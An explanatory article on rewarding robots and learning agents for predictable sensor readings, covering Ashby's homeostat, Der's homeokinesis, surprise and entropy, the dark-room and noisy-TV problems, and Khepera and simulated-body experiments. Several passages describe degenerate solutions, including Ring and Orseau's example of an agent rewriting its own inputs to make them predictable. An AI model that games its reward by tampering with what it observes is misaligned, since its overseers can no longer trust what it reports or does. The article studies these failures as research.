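# Rewarding agents for predictability: homeokinesis, surprise minimisation and the dark-room problem

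## What it means to reward an agent for predictability

In robotics and machine learning, an agent is a machine or program that receives sensor readings and chooses actions. Designers usually direct it by rewarding it for a task, such as giving it points for reaching a charger. A smaller line of research, going back to the late 1990s, sets no task. Designers instead reward the agent when its sensor readings match its own predictions, and hope that lively, well-coordinated behaviour will emerge. But a robot can score perfectly by standing still, and much of the later work has tried to prevent this without reintroducing a task.

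### From homeostasis to robots without tasks

The idea comes from physiology. Homeostasis is the active maintenance of a steady state inside a body. For example, core temperature stays near 37 degrees even when the weather changes. *From Claude Bernard to Walter Cannon. Emergence of the concept of homeostasis* (2008) traces the concept from Bernard, who had ideas about how organisms stabilise themselves against outside disturbances, to Cannon, who gave those ideas a settled form.

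In 1948 the British psychiatrist William Ross Ashby finished a machine that did something similar with magnets, and called it the homeostat. Time's *The Thinking Machine* described a black apparatus that looked like four batteries in a square, with a small magnet swinging above each. Each unit fed into the others, so a push on one magnet could disturb them all. After a small push, feedback pulled the magnets back to centre. If the wiring amplified the disturbance instead and a magnet swung past its limit, a switch changed that unit's setting at random, and kept changing it until all four magnets came to rest. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on such systems, describes a regulator that can reorganise itself when its current feedback no longer works, and says this could be called learning. However, Ashby had chosen what the machine would hold steady, and once it settled, it did nothing until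 somebody pushed it.

Ralf Der, a researcher at the University of Leipzig, kept the inward-looking part but changed what the machine regulates. *Homeokinesis* proposes that the agent carry a model of its own behaviour and learn from the mismatch between the model's predictions and what happens. Homeokinesis is Der's name for a dynamic counterpart of homeostasis. The agent's readings only have to stay close to the model's predictions, so quantities such as temperature and position can vary.

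One reason for wanting such a drive was to save designers work. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, pointed out that a robot which learns throughout its life should eventually perform thousands of tasks, and that writing a separate reward for each would be daunting. Designers are also bad at guessing which easier exercises would help, because a learning program's biases are often not intuitive. Der and Liebscher, in *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity*, objected on principle that a task reward brings in meaning from outside, and so amounts to another way of programming the robot. Their dream, as they called it, was an objective that would get a blank controller to start moving and play with a ball, whatever its sensors and whether it had wheels or legs. In an interview for the Max Planck Society's *Robots start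 learning*, Der later compared the approach to raising children, where one can tell them exactly what to do or watch what they do best and encourage that.

*The Playful Machine* (Der and Martius, 2011) poses the problem as a thought experiment in which robots have unlimited electricity and no tasks or outside pressure. Why should such a robot do anything? Psychologists had already debated a similar question. According to Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Festinger in 1957 and Kagan in 1972 explained motivation as a drive to reduce dissonance or uncertainty, and critics replied that people also seek uncertainty. Robot designers met the same objection in a more concrete form.

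### What the agent can measure

An agent's actions change what it senses, which in turn determines its next actions. This cycle is called the sensorimotor loop. In the notation of *Higher coordination with less control* (2009), the world has a state $W_t$ at time $t$ and produces a sensor state $S_t$. The controller responds with an action, which together with $W_t$ produces the next world state $W_{t+1}$. For example, when a robot approaches a wall, its proximity sensor reading rises, the robot turns away, and the reading falls.

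*Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (2013) counts the robot's own body as part of the world, $W$, because the controller can observe the body only through its sensors. When a wheel slips, for example, the controller receives only the sensor readings that the slip produces. A drive that the agent computes for itself can therefore use its sensor readings, its actions and the internal state of its controller, but not $W$ directly.

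A reward for predictability is an intrinsic reward. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires that an intrinsic reward come only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, not from hidden properties of the environment. Oudeyer and Kaplan also require that the reward not depend on what a sensor channel means. A reward for a full battery arises inside the robot, but it fails their definition because someone had to mark one channel as the battery. A reward for correct prediction meets it because it works the same way on any channel.

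To compute it, the agent needs a forward model, a learned predictor of its next sensor readings. Der and Liebscher write the readings as a list of numbers $x_t$ and the controller as a function $K$ with adjustable parameters $c$, so that the action is $y_t = K(x_t; c)$. The forward model has parameters $m$ and predicts a change from the present readings:

$$x^{\text{pred}}_{t+1} = x_t + M(x_t, y_t; m)$$

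The prediction error is the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

$$E_t = \lVert x_{t+1} - x^{\text{pred}}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

If a distance sensor shows 40, the model predicts 35 after a step forward, and the sensor then shows 32, the squared error $E_t$ is 9. The simplest reward for predictability is $r_t = -E_t$. Oudeyer and Kaplan call the variant $r_t = C/E_t$, with $C$ a constant, familiarity motivation, and remark that it will typically not push an organism to explore. This variant also grows without limit as the error approaches zero, so the reward would be infinite in a perfectly quiet place.

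Many models give probabilities instead of a single guess. Surprise is then the negative logarithm of the probability $q(x)$ that the model gave to what the agent went on to observe:

$$\text{surprise}(x) = -\log_2 q(x)$$

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. An outcome has 1 bit of surprise if the model gave it probability 1/2, 3 bits if the model gave it 1/8, and none if the model was certain of it. Squared error is a special case of surprise. If the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$ around its prediction, surprise in natural-logarithm units equals the squared error $E_t$ divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant, so reducing either one reduces the other.

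Entropy is the average surprise of a source under its true probabilities $p$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. In Belikov's example, ten equally likely outcomes have an entropy of about 3.32 bits. Entropy is zero only if a single outcome can occur.

Average surprise can be higher than the source's entropy because it also depends on the model. For example, if a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 but the coin is fair, the surprise is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails, an average of 1.74 bits. The coin's entropy is 1 bit, and the other 0.74 bits come from the model being wrong.

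The last quantity concerns how much one thing tells about another. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the entropy left in $Y$, on average, once $Z$ is known. Mutual information is the drop:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

Suppose a lamp is on half the time and its switch always controls it. The lamp's state has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the switch's position reduces that to zero, so the mutual information between the switch and the lamp is 1 bit. If the switch were broken, the mutual information would be zero. It would also be zero if the lamp were always on, because there would be no entropy to remove.

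### Four ways to make the error small

The coin example generalises. Average surprise always splits into the entropy of the source and a penalty for the model's mistakes:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log_2 q(X)] = H(X) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. For a forward model, the entropy is the conditional entropy $H(X_{t+1} \mid X_t, Y_t)$, since the model takes the present reading $X_t$ and the action $Y_t$ as inputs.

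An agent can lower the penalty by improving its model. It learns that doors swing when pushed, and doors stop surprising it.

The agent's other options all lower the entropy of what it senses. It can make the world more orderly by holding a rolling ball or shutting a banging window. It can move to a place where nothing happens. Or it can change what it senses without changing the world, by covering its camera or feeding itself a recording.

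Designers want the better model and the more orderly world, and they regard withdrawal and tampering as degenerate solutions, meaning behaviour that scores at or near the best on the objective without showing any of the behaviour they wanted. Withdrawal has two common forms. In the do-nothing solution, the agent stays at rest because rest is perfectly predictable. In the dark-room solution, it goes to, or stays in, a place where nothing happens (the phrase is familiar from a dispute over whether brains minimise surprise). Der and Liebscher found the do-nothing solution in every objective on their list, which included predictable readings, moderately complex movement and staying in states where control remains possible. Der and Martius call the outcome the "lazy robot effect", and add that doing nothing is perfectly predictable at least in a static environment. A robot at rest on a rolling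 ship would still have changing sensor readings to predict.

Ring and Orseau give a theoretical example of tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their idealised agent earns one point for each correct prediction and has access to a device that can rewrite its inputs. They argue that once the agent is sufficiently convinced that the device exists, it will program the device to replace its real observations with a predictable sequence, because the real ones might cause errors.

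The formula for $E_t$ does not distinguish between these four routes. It contains readings and predictions but no term for $W$, so a tidy room and a taped-over camera can produce the same numbers. A person watching from outside sees the difference at once, but an intrinsic reward, by definition, cannot depend on what that person sees.

The learning rules make matters worse. Der and Liebscher adjust both sets of parameters down the slope of the same error,

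$$\Delta m = -\eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial m}, \qquad \Delta c = -\varepsilon \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial c},$$

where $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are learning rates, and they let the model learn much more slowly than the controller. Most of the reduction then has to come from behaviour. A controller of this kind doesn't plan a trip to a dark room. It slides into whatever quiet behaviour lies nearest, which for a robot free to choose its own speed tends to be rest. An agent that maximises the sum of its future rewards, as in standard reinforcement learning, is a different matter: it will put up with a noisy corridor if a long enough stay in a silent room lies at the end of it.

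### Three rooms

The exact wording of the objective matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. A robot has one sensor with eight possible values and a choice of three rooms. The dark room always gives the same reading. The static room gives all eight values with equal probability, and each reading is independent of the last. In the workshop, the robot repeats four actions in a fixed order, and each action produces a different reading.

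| Room | Entropy of a reading (bits) | Entropy given the previous reading (bits) | Mutual information between the two (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static room | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Workshop | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the workshop, each of the four readings occurs a quarter of the time, so the entropy of a reading is 2 bits. But the order is fixed, so the previous reading determines the next one. In the static room, the previous reading doesn't help predict the next one. Belikov draws the same contrast with images. The patches of a blank picture have no variation to explain, and a patch of pure noise gives no information about its neighbour. Patches share information only in pictures that are both varied and regular.

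A designer would surely choose the workshop over the other rooms, because there the robot does several things and can predict the result of each, but none of the simple objectives reliably selects it.

An agent that minimises prediction error and has a perfect model scores the same in the dark room and the workshop, because its error is zero in both. A little noise in the workshop breaks the tie. If one workshop reading in a hundred comes out as one of the other three values at random, about 0.1 bits of entropy remain even for a model that knows the action, so the agent scores better in the dark room. Staying in the workshop doesn't guarantee activity either, because a robot that repeats a single action there gets a constant reading, as it would in the dark room.

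While the model is still learning, the dark room produces less total surprise than the workshop. Suppose an untrained model assigns equal probability to each of the eight values and learns each transition after seeing it once. The dark room then produces 3 bits of surprise once, while the workshop produces 3 bits at each of the four steps in its cycle, 12 in all. An agent penalised for this surprise will choose the dark room just when a designer would like it to be gathering experience.

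An agent that minimises the entropy of its readings always prefers the dark room, where the entropy is 0 bits, against 2 and 3 bits for the alternatives. Learning can't change this, because the workshop's 2 bits measure how varied its readings are, regardless of what the agent knows. "Minimise surprise" can describe both cases, depending on the model used to calculate surprise. If the model predicts each reading from the previous one, a fully trained agent has no surprise left in the workshop. If it only tracks how often each value occurs, the average surprise there stays at 2 bits however much the agent learns.

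An apparent fix is to reverse the sign and reward the agent for surprise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the classic version, proposed in February 1991, in which the agent's reward is its model's prediction error, so that it returns to whatever it doesn't yet understand. Such an agent leaves the dark room at once. It stays in the workshop for about four steps, until its model has learned the cycle, and then gets stuck in the static room, where every step brings 3 bits of surprise that learning can't reduce. This is the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent that seeks surprise gets stuck on noise it can never learn to predict. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs* (2021) explains the name with the example of a naively curious agent that dwells on the unpredictability of a noisy television screen.

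The noise can come from a deterministic process. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that discovers how to run into a wall at high speed. The bounce obeys classical mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so in practice the prediction error never goes away. The robot therefore keeps ramming the wall and may damage itself.

Belikov considers the problem easy to work around by training a second model to infer which action led from one reading to the next, and computing surprise only on the features that model uses. This excludes anything the agent can't affect, such as an ordinary television, but it fails once the agent can change the channel. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021) describes how Burda and colleagues gave an agent with features of this kind a remote control for a noisy television. The noise then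 depended on the agent's actions, so the method no longer excluded it.

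## A wheeled robot that learns to keep its sensor readings steady

One response to the dark room is to reverse the sign. Ralf Der's group in Leipzig instead kept predictability as the objective and tried it on real robots. Der had set out the idea with Ulrich Steinmetz and Frank Pasemann in *Homeokinesis*, a paper submitted in February 1999. They started from artificial evolution, in which a program breeds robot controllers over many generations and keeps the better ones. This goes much faster if each individual also learns during its lifetime, but the usual learning methods need a specific goal, which designers often can't provide.

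The three proposed that the agent learn from the mismatch between its model and its behaviour instead. They called the principle "completely unspecific" but still expected it to produce specific, seemingly goal-directed behaviour. This depended on the designer giving the model adequate structural complexity, because otherwise smooth, controlled behaviour would not minimise the mismatch. On a web page about the project, Der added that evolution could produce different kinds of behaviour by varying the model.

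In a follow-up, *Self-organized acquisition of situated behaviors*, Der (2001) tried a related learning rule on small Khepera robots in several environments. Der and Liebscher (2002) gave the fullest account of what such a robot does.

### One neuron and a forecast of no change

Keßler (2003), in *Selbstorganisation und Lernen*, describes the Khepera as an inexpensive desktop robot with two motors and eight infrared sensors, which respond to nearby objects. Der and Liebscher set it moving forward at a fixed speed and left only the steering to the controller, which was a single artificial neuron:

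$$y = \tanh\left(\sum_i c_i x_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the reading of sensor $i$, $c_i$ is the weight on that reading, and $y$ is the turning speed the robot should adopt. The function $\tanh$ squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, so the output runs from a hard turn one way to a hard turn the other. All the weights start at zero, so at first the robot doesn't react to its sensors and drives straight ahead whatever is in front of it.

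The forward model was even simpler than the controller. Der and Liebscher set its predicted change to zero, so it always forecast that the next readings would equal the present ones, and it had nothing to learn. The prediction error is then the total squared change in the readings over one step:

$$E = \sum_j (\Delta x_j)^2$$

If one reading rises from 0.4 to 0.5, another falls from 0.2 to 0, and the rest don't change, $E$ is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

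This choice of model makes the objective much narrower, because "predictable" now means "constant". A robot that ran through a varied but perfectly regular routine, as in the workshop example, would be penalised at every step. The set-up is rather close to Ashby's homeostat. The main difference is that nobody chose the values to hold steady, so any set of readings will do as long as it stays the same.

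### Learning from a wobble

To reduce $E$, the robot has to find which way to change its weights. This is difficult because the weights affect $E$ only through the world. Changing a weight changes how the robot turns, which changes where it ends up and therefore its sensor readings. The model can't predict this effect because its forecast doesn't depend on the action.

Der and Liebscher got round this with what they called a simple trick. They added a small oscillation $h(t)$ to the neuron's input,

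$$y = \tanh\left(\sum_i c_i x_i + h(t)\right),$$

so that the robot wobbled slightly as it drove, and they changed the weights at each step by

$$\Delta c_i = -\varepsilon \, x_i \, h(t) \, E,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, which they set rather high, at 0.7. Those two equations are the complete algorithm, and it ran on the robot's own chip.

The rule works by comparing the two halves of the wobble. Suppose the readings change more when the oscillation nudges the steering one way than when it nudges it the other way. Then the first direction is the worse one, and the weights should shift so that the robot steers less that way in the same situation. Multiplying $h$ by $E$ does the comparison automatically. For a small nudge, the error is roughly

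$$E \approx E_0 + h \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial z},$$

where $z$ is the neuron's input and $E_0$ is the error without any nudge. Multiply by $h$ and average over a full oscillation. The $E_0$ part cancels, because $h$ is positive as often as it is negative, and what remains is the average of $h^2$ times the slope $\partial E / \partial z$. Since $h^2$ is never negative, the sign is always that of the slope. The factor $x_i$ then assigns each weight its share, because changing $c_i$ moves $z$ in proportion to $x_i$.

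In an invented example, one sensor reads 0.5, a nudge of +0.1 gives an error of 0.30, and a nudge of −0.1 gives an error of 0.20. The first nudge changes the weight by −0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.30 = −0.0105, and the second changes it by +0.0070. The net change is −0.0035, so the next time the sensor reads 0.5, the robot steers slightly less in the direction that gave the larger error.

The cancellation only works if little else changes during one oscillation. The robot must therefore wobble fast enough to cover very little ground per cycle, but its inertia delays its response to each nudge. Der and Liebscher found the choice of frequency and amplitude "a little critical". The method failed on a second robot, a Pioneer with a camera, because the Pioneer responded more slowly and the ball it was supposed to follow moved too fast compared with any wobble it could carry out. Der and Liebscher tried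 treating the ball's own random movements as if they were nudges to the steering, but this worked only if the trainer moved the ball with the right statistics, which was hard to do. They regarded the problem as a technicality of obtaining the gradient, not a flaw in the principle. That seems fair, though the problem also comes from using a model that leaves out the action.

### Walls and table-tennis balls

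On the Khepera, the method worked within minutes. In one run, the robot had a wall on its left and learned, after a very short initial period, to follow the inside of a circular wall of about 80 cm. After about 200 steps of roughly 2 cm each, Der and Liebscher moved it to the outside of a smaller circle of about 60 cm, where following the wall means curving the opposite way. The robot adapted quickly and followed the new wall for about 400 steps. An outside disturbance then made it follow the wall more closely, and this behaviour was completely stable.

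Wall following suits the objective because a robot driving parallel to a wall stays at the same distance from it. Keßler points out that the present readings are a correct forecast of the next ones exactly when this distance stays the same. If the robot drives at an angle to the wall, the readings rise or fall at every step. Following a circular wall differs only in that the robot must also turn at a constant rate.

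In the ball experiment, a trainer first had to hold a table-tennis ball in front of the moving robot for a while. After about 40 cm, the robot could keep the ball between its front sensors by itself, as long as it was fast enough to keep up. The weights settled after about 40 steps. Following the ball again keeps the sensor readings steady, because they stay the same from step to step when the ball stays in the same place relative to the robot. If the ball drifts to one side, the readings change, and the robot can undo the change by turning after it.

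Der and Liebscher then repeated the experiment with a robot whose right front sensor was damaged, and it still learned to balance the ball. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the learning rule was responsible for the behaviour. A designer writing a ball-following program by hand would assume that the left and right sensors match, and would have to rewrite the program when one broke. The learning rule doesn't make that assumption, since it adjusts each weight according to the readings from its own sensor.

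The trainer's choice of starting position could also lead the robot to avoid obstacles, pass through narrow corridors or follow walls in several ways. Der and Liebscher often saw the controller drift towards the version of a behaviour in which control was safest, and they attributed this to noise combined with the neuron's nonlinearity. They plotted one run for each main result and gave no failure rate, so the figure of 40 steps shows how fast the robot can learn, but not how reliably.

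### What the fixed speed was hiding

All of these behaviours depended on the robot being unable to stop. In a static room, a robot at rest has constant readings, so $E$ is zero, and even skilled wall following cannot make it lower.

The learning rule would also keep it there. Every weight change has $E$ as a factor, so once the readings stop changing, the weights do too. Keßler concludes that if the same kind of controller also set the speed, the robot would never leave its starting state. Real sensors are noisy, so $E$ would not be exactly zero, but noise unrelated to the wobble pushes the weights up as often as down. Doing nothing therefore gets the best available score, and it is also where an untrained robot begins.

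A robot with a proper learned model runs into the same trouble as one that crudely forecasts no change. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents*, Bliek (2013) simulated a camera that saw 32 × 32 pixels of a 512 × 512 greyscale picture. At each step it could move one pixel up, down, left or right, or stand still. A small neural network learned to predict the next view from the present view and the movement. One of the control methods repeated the action from whichever recent step had the smallest prediction error.

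Standing still usually gave the smallest error, so the camera often chose it. No exploration emerged over 5,000 steps, even though the program picked a random action instead with a probability of 0.2 at each step. This method had the lowest prediction error of the four Bliek compared, so it was the most successful by its own measure. A camera that moved entirely at random also stayed near its starting point, so random movement is evidently too weak a drive for exploration. The Khepera's forward speed was effective because it kept pushing the robot in one direction, which took it to new places.

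In *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity*, Le Goff, Smith and Hart (2026) use a homeokinetic controller to check quickly whether robot bodies designed by an evolutionary program can move. They too state that a robot which maximises only predictability will remain still, so their controller also rewards actions that strongly affect the sensor readings.

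Der and Liebscher found the same empty solution in their other objectives. One of these, sustained control, requires the agent to end each cycle of sensing and acting in a state where it can still control itself as safely as before. A robot that hasn't moved meets this requirement because it is still in the state it started from.

The objection applies less clearly to moderate complexity of movement as they described it, which required that the robot neither stall nor move chaotically. Taken literally, this rules out rest. But they had no general way to measure complexity across different robots, and in practice they used the gap between the complexity of the model and that of the outside world. A motionless robot in a static room closes this gap completely if its model predicts no change, so the objection holds for the version they could compute.

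### A drive added by hand

The first remedy was to fix the forward speed, which was a good choice for the Khepera. It requires setting only one number, prevents the robot from choosing to rest, and leaves the objective unchanged. Some trivial solutions remain in principle. A robot pressed nose-first against a wall with its wheels slipping has constant readings, and so does a robot crossing an open floor with nothing in range of its sensors. The open floor matters little in a small arena, because when all the readings are zero, the neuron's output is also zero apart from the wobble, and the robot drives roughly straight until it meets something.

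By fixing the forward speed, the designers put back by hand part of what they had hoped would emerge, the movement itself. For a wheeled robot this seems a small loss, because forward motion is one constant. A legged robot would need a working gait instead, and finding one is most of the difficulty in controlling such a robot. The remedy therefore requires more design by hand for the robots where a general principle would be most useful.

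The trainer's part is harder to judge. Nobody scored the robot or told it how to steer, and the weights came entirely from the learning rule. But the trainer held the ball in place until the robot could keep it there, and repeatedly restarted the robot at a convenient angle to the wall so that it would, in Der and Liebscher's phrase, feel the benefit of driving parallel. They acknowledged this, calling the behaviours contingent, meaning that the surroundings determined which one appeared, and counted it an advantage that a person could influence the outcome by interacting with the robot. The objective accounts for how the Khepera came to steer so well, but not for why it pushed a ball, which the trainer had chosen.

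Der did not regard the supplied drive as a permanent solution. Der and Liebscher said in 2002 that the drive ought to emerge as well, and in the second half of their paper they replaced the fixed forward speed with the time-loop error, an objective under which the robot sets itself in motion. Looking back in *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, Der (2008) wrote that overall stasis cannot be the best working regime for an agent that is supposed to behave.

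## Homeokinesis: making rest unstable

To get rid of the fixed forward speed, Der and Liebscher reversed the model's direction. The new model reconstructs the previous readings from the ones that have just arrived, whereas the Khepera's model had forecast the next readings from the present ones. On his web page, Der reports that robots with such a retrospective model developed a drive for activity by themselves.

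### One step forward, one step back

Der and Liebscher call the round trip a time loop. It begins with the present readings $x_t$. The robot acts, the world responds, and the sensors deliver $x_{t+1}$. The model then steps back from $x_{t+1}$ to a reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ of the starting point. The time-loop error is the squared gap between the start and its reconstruction:

$$F = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2$$

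Only the first step passes through the real world, where wheels slip and floors are uneven. The model's prediction error from that step, $\xi$, is part of $x_{t+1}$ at the start of the backward step, which can shrink or enlarge it.

Suppose a robot senses only its own speed, and its controller sets the next speed to $c$ times the present one. With $c = 0.5$, a speed of 0.2 should fall to 0.1, but a bump adds 0.02, so the sensor shows 0.12. The model estimates the starting speed by dividing this reading by 0.5, which gives 0.24, an error of 0.04. With $c = 2$, the speed should rise to 0.4, the same bump makes it 0.42, and dividing by 2 gives 0.21, an error of only 0.01.

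So a controller that damps disturbances has a large error when the model runs backward in time. A marble in a bowl ends up near the bottom wherever it starts, so a small mistake about where it ended implies a large mistake about where it began. Similarly, a robot with a low $c$ always slows to a standstill, which makes its past hard to reconstruct.

Der and Martius introduce homeokinesis in *A General Approach to Self-Organization*, a chapter of *The Playful Machine*. They conclude there that a homeostatic controller, which learns to damp disturbances, can't have its own drive to explore.

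### How long the robot stays at rest

The same robot is simple enough to work out in full. Its speed follows

$$x_{t+1} = c\,x_t + \xi,$$

and the backward model divides by $c$:

$$\hat{x}_t = \frac{x_{t+1}}{c} = x_t + \frac{\xi}{c}, \qquad F = \frac{\xi^2}{c^2}.$$

The ordinary prediction error here is $\xi^2$, whatever the value of $c$, so minimising it gives the controller no reason to change. The time-loop error does depend on $c$. Moving $c$ down the slope of $F$, and absorbing a factor of 2 into the learning rate $\varepsilon$, gives

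$$\Delta c = \frac{\varepsilon\,\xi^2}{c^3}.$$

For positive $c$ this is never negative, so $c$ can only grow. While $c$ is below 1, any speed dies away and the robot stays near rest. Once $c$ passes 1, small disturbances grow from step to step and the robot starts to move. The equations are the same for forwards and backwards motion, so noise determines which way it goes. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking.

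The rule also gives the waiting time. Treating the steps as continuous and averaging over the noise,

$$c^4 = c_0^4 + 4\,\varepsilon\xi^2\,t.$$

If $\varepsilon\xi^2$ is 0.001 and $c$ starts at 0.5, $c$ passes 1 after about 234 steps and reaches 2 after about 3,980. So $c$ grows as the fourth root of time. Der and Liebscher say it grows as the square root, but that doesn't follow from their rule. The error matters little in practice, because in most of their experiments they left out the denominator of the learning rate, and they saw no qualitative difference in the learning. Without the denominator, the rule near rest becomes $\Delta c = \varepsilon\xi^2 c$, so $c$ grows exponentially and, with the same numbers, passes 1 after about 693 steps.

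### Two speeds and a bias

A real robot can't accelerate for ever. Der and Liebscher therefore limited the speed with the same $\tanh$ function as in the Khepera's steering neuron, and added a bias $h$:

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(c\,x_t + h) + \xi$$

With $h = 0$ and $c$ below 1, the robot still settles at rest. When $c$ is above 1, rest is unstable, and a small disturbance sends the robot towards one of two stable speeds, one forwards and one backwards.

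Smith Bize (2015), in *Self-Organisation of Internal Models in Autonomous Robots*, writes the learning rules for this robot as

$$\Delta c = \tilde{\varepsilon}\,(1 - 2c\,x\,y), \qquad \Delta h = -2\,\tilde{\varepsilon}\,c\,y,$$

where $y$ is the speed that the controller asks for and $\tilde{\varepsilon}$ is a positive factor proportional to $\xi^2$. At rest, $x$ and $y$ are zero and $c$ grows as before. In motion, the second term counteracts the growth, and $c$ settles near 1.19, with stable speeds of about 0.65 in either direction.

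The bias $h$ always moves against the direction of travel. While the robot drives forwards, $h$ falls, but at first this changes the speed only a little. At $c = 1.19$, the forward speed stops being stable when $h$ reaches about −0.05, and the robot switches to reverse. Then $h$ rises, and it has to reach about +0.05 before the robot drives forwards again. This lag, called hysteresis, makes the robot drive to and fro without any timer or plan.

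Der and Liebscher tried this on the Khepera and the larger Pioneer. The robots alternated between driving forwards and backwards, over distances that depended on the noise and the learning rate. Their reaction to obstacles was more useful. When a robot hits something, its wheels stop although the controller is still commanding them to turn, so $\xi$ jumps. If a collision raises the disturbance from its usual 0.02 to 0.65, $\xi^2$ and the speed of learning both rise about a thousandfold. The bias then falls quickly and the robot backs away. According to Der and Liebscher, the robot survived in nearly arbitrary environments without getting stuck in corners, though it had no rule for obstacles.

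In the $\tanh$ robot with a fixed $c$, the time-loop error is still lower at rest than in motion. The error is $\xi^2$ divided by the square of the loop's slope, $c(1-y^2)$. With $c = 1.19$, the slope is 1.19 at rest and 0.69 at the stable speed, so the error is about three times larger when the robot drives. A robot that could stay at rest with a high $c$ would therefore score better than one that moves. The learning rule prevents this degenerate solution by making rest unstable, so small disturbances grow until the robot moves.

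### Many sensors and a matrix that may not invert

With many sensors and motors, one number no longer describes how sensitive the robot is. Martius, Der and Herrmann (2014), in *Robot Learning by Guided Self-Organization*, let $\psi$ stand for the controller and forward model together, so that $x_{t+1} = \psi(x_t) + \xi_{t+1}$. They then collect the slopes in a matrix $L$, the Jacobian. Each entry gives the effect of a small change in one present reading on one predicted reading. Going back through the model means applying the inverse of this matrix to the prediction error:

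$$v_t = L^{-1}\xi_{t+1}, \qquad E = \lVert v_t \rVert^2 = \xi_{t+1}^{\top}(LL^{\top})^{-1}\xi_{t+1}$$

The vector $v_t$ is the change in the present readings that would have made the prediction come true. With one sensor, $L$ is the slope in the earlier formula.

The inverse gives the most weight to errors in the least responsive channels. Suppose a robot has two independent channels with slopes of 2 and 0.1, and the prediction error is 0.1 in each. The first contributes (0.1/2)² = 0.0025 to $E$, and the second contributes (0.1/0.1)² = 1. Nearly all the learning then goes into raising the second channel's slope.

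This also causes numerical trouble. If the second slope were 0.001, its contribution would be 10,000, and the gradient, which grows as the inverse cube of the slope, would be a million times larger than before. If the slope is exactly zero, the inverse doesn't exist. This happens constantly in robots with more sensors than motors when the forward model uses only the motor commands, because two motors can't produce eight independent effects. Martius and colleagues use a pseudoinverse, which inverts only the directions that respond. Smith Bize mentions adding a small random matrix to $L$ as an alternative. These fixes work in practice, but the robot then no longer follows the formula's objective exactly.

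### A ball, a string of beads and a cricket

The time-loop error produced its most interesting behaviour in bodies that nobody would know how to control by hand. Martius and colleagues describe a simulated sphere in which motors slide three weights, each along its own perpendicular axis. At first the sphere only trembles with sensor noise. As the learning rule raises the feedback, the trembling grows until the sphere rolls off in one direction, usually turning about one of its axes and steering with the weight on that axis. During a ten-minute run it rolled about each of the three axes in turn and also about a fourth, slanted one.

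The sphere has a motor for every axis, but *A Sensor-Based Learning Algorithm for the Self-Organization of Robot Behavior* (Hesse, Martius, Der and colleagues, 2009) uses a body with far fewer motors than moving parts. The "skidding snake" is a simulated string of ten heavy spheres joined like beads. Only the head receives a force, in any direction parallel to the ground, and the only sensor readings are the head's two velocity components. Friction on the other nine spheres prevents the head from dragging them freely.

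For the first 18,000 steps, or about three minutes of simulated time, the head swayed slightly and the readings fluctuated around zero. The controller then began to respond to the body's swaying and amplified it. The snake meandered, and eventually the whole body whirled around its centre. The spheres in the two halves spun in opposite directions, fast enough for gyroscopic effects to keep the body stiff. Once the whirling had started, the controller's weights fell again, because sustaining it took less force than starting it. A collision with a wall around step 29,000 slowed the rotation, but it then returned to its former frequency.

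The snake illustrates how the two factors in the error work together. High sensitivity accounts for the growing sway, but many other movements could also have grown. Hesse and colleagues attribute the whirling to its predictability, because the body responds to the head much more regularly when it rotates as a whole. They plot only one run in detail, so it is less clear how often a snake ends up whirling.

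A simulated cricket with twelve motorised and fourteen passive joints provides a check on the theory. Martius and colleagues measured how much the loop multiplied a small disturbance in its most responsive pattern of movement. The average was about 1.2, close to the value of $c$ at which the one-wheel equations settle. The cricket swayed, wobbled and jumped, but did not keep up any movement for long.

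High feedback is enough to keep a robot moving, but the robot also has to learn at a suitable speed to vary what it does. A student project by Olsen and Quoika, *Sphere Robot With Sox Controller In Different Terrains*, illustrates the difference. With learning switched off and the weights left at starting values that already made the sphere move, it rolled in a steady circle inside a round basin. With moderate learning rates, the circles varied in size. When Olsen and Quoika set the controller's learning rate to ten times the recommended maximum, the sphere hardly ever left one jerky pattern.

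### Getting something useful out of it

The time-loop error does not distinguish useful movements from useless ones. Der tested a simulated dog in three concentric squares with barriers of increasing height. About an hour after starting in the middle, it was probing the outermost barrier with its legs, and several minutes later it climbed out. But he adds that the dog does not aim to cross barriers and often turns back.

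This doesn't matter for a quick check of whether a robot body can move, such as Le Goff, Smith and Hart's. Most robots need a goal, however, and simply adding one to the objective works badly. Martius and colleagues explain that the time-loop error often varies over several orders of magnitude, so a fixed weighting would let one term drown out the other. They instead rescale the gradient of the goal error $E_G$ with a matrix $Q$, computed from the loop's current sensitivity, and mix the two:

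$$\frac{\Delta C}{\varepsilon} = -(1-\gamma)\frac{\partial E}{\partial C} - \gamma\, Q\,\frac{\partial E_G}{\partial C}$$

Here $C$ is the matrix of controller weights, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance, from 0 (no guidance) to 1 (only guidance). They call the approach guided self-organisation.

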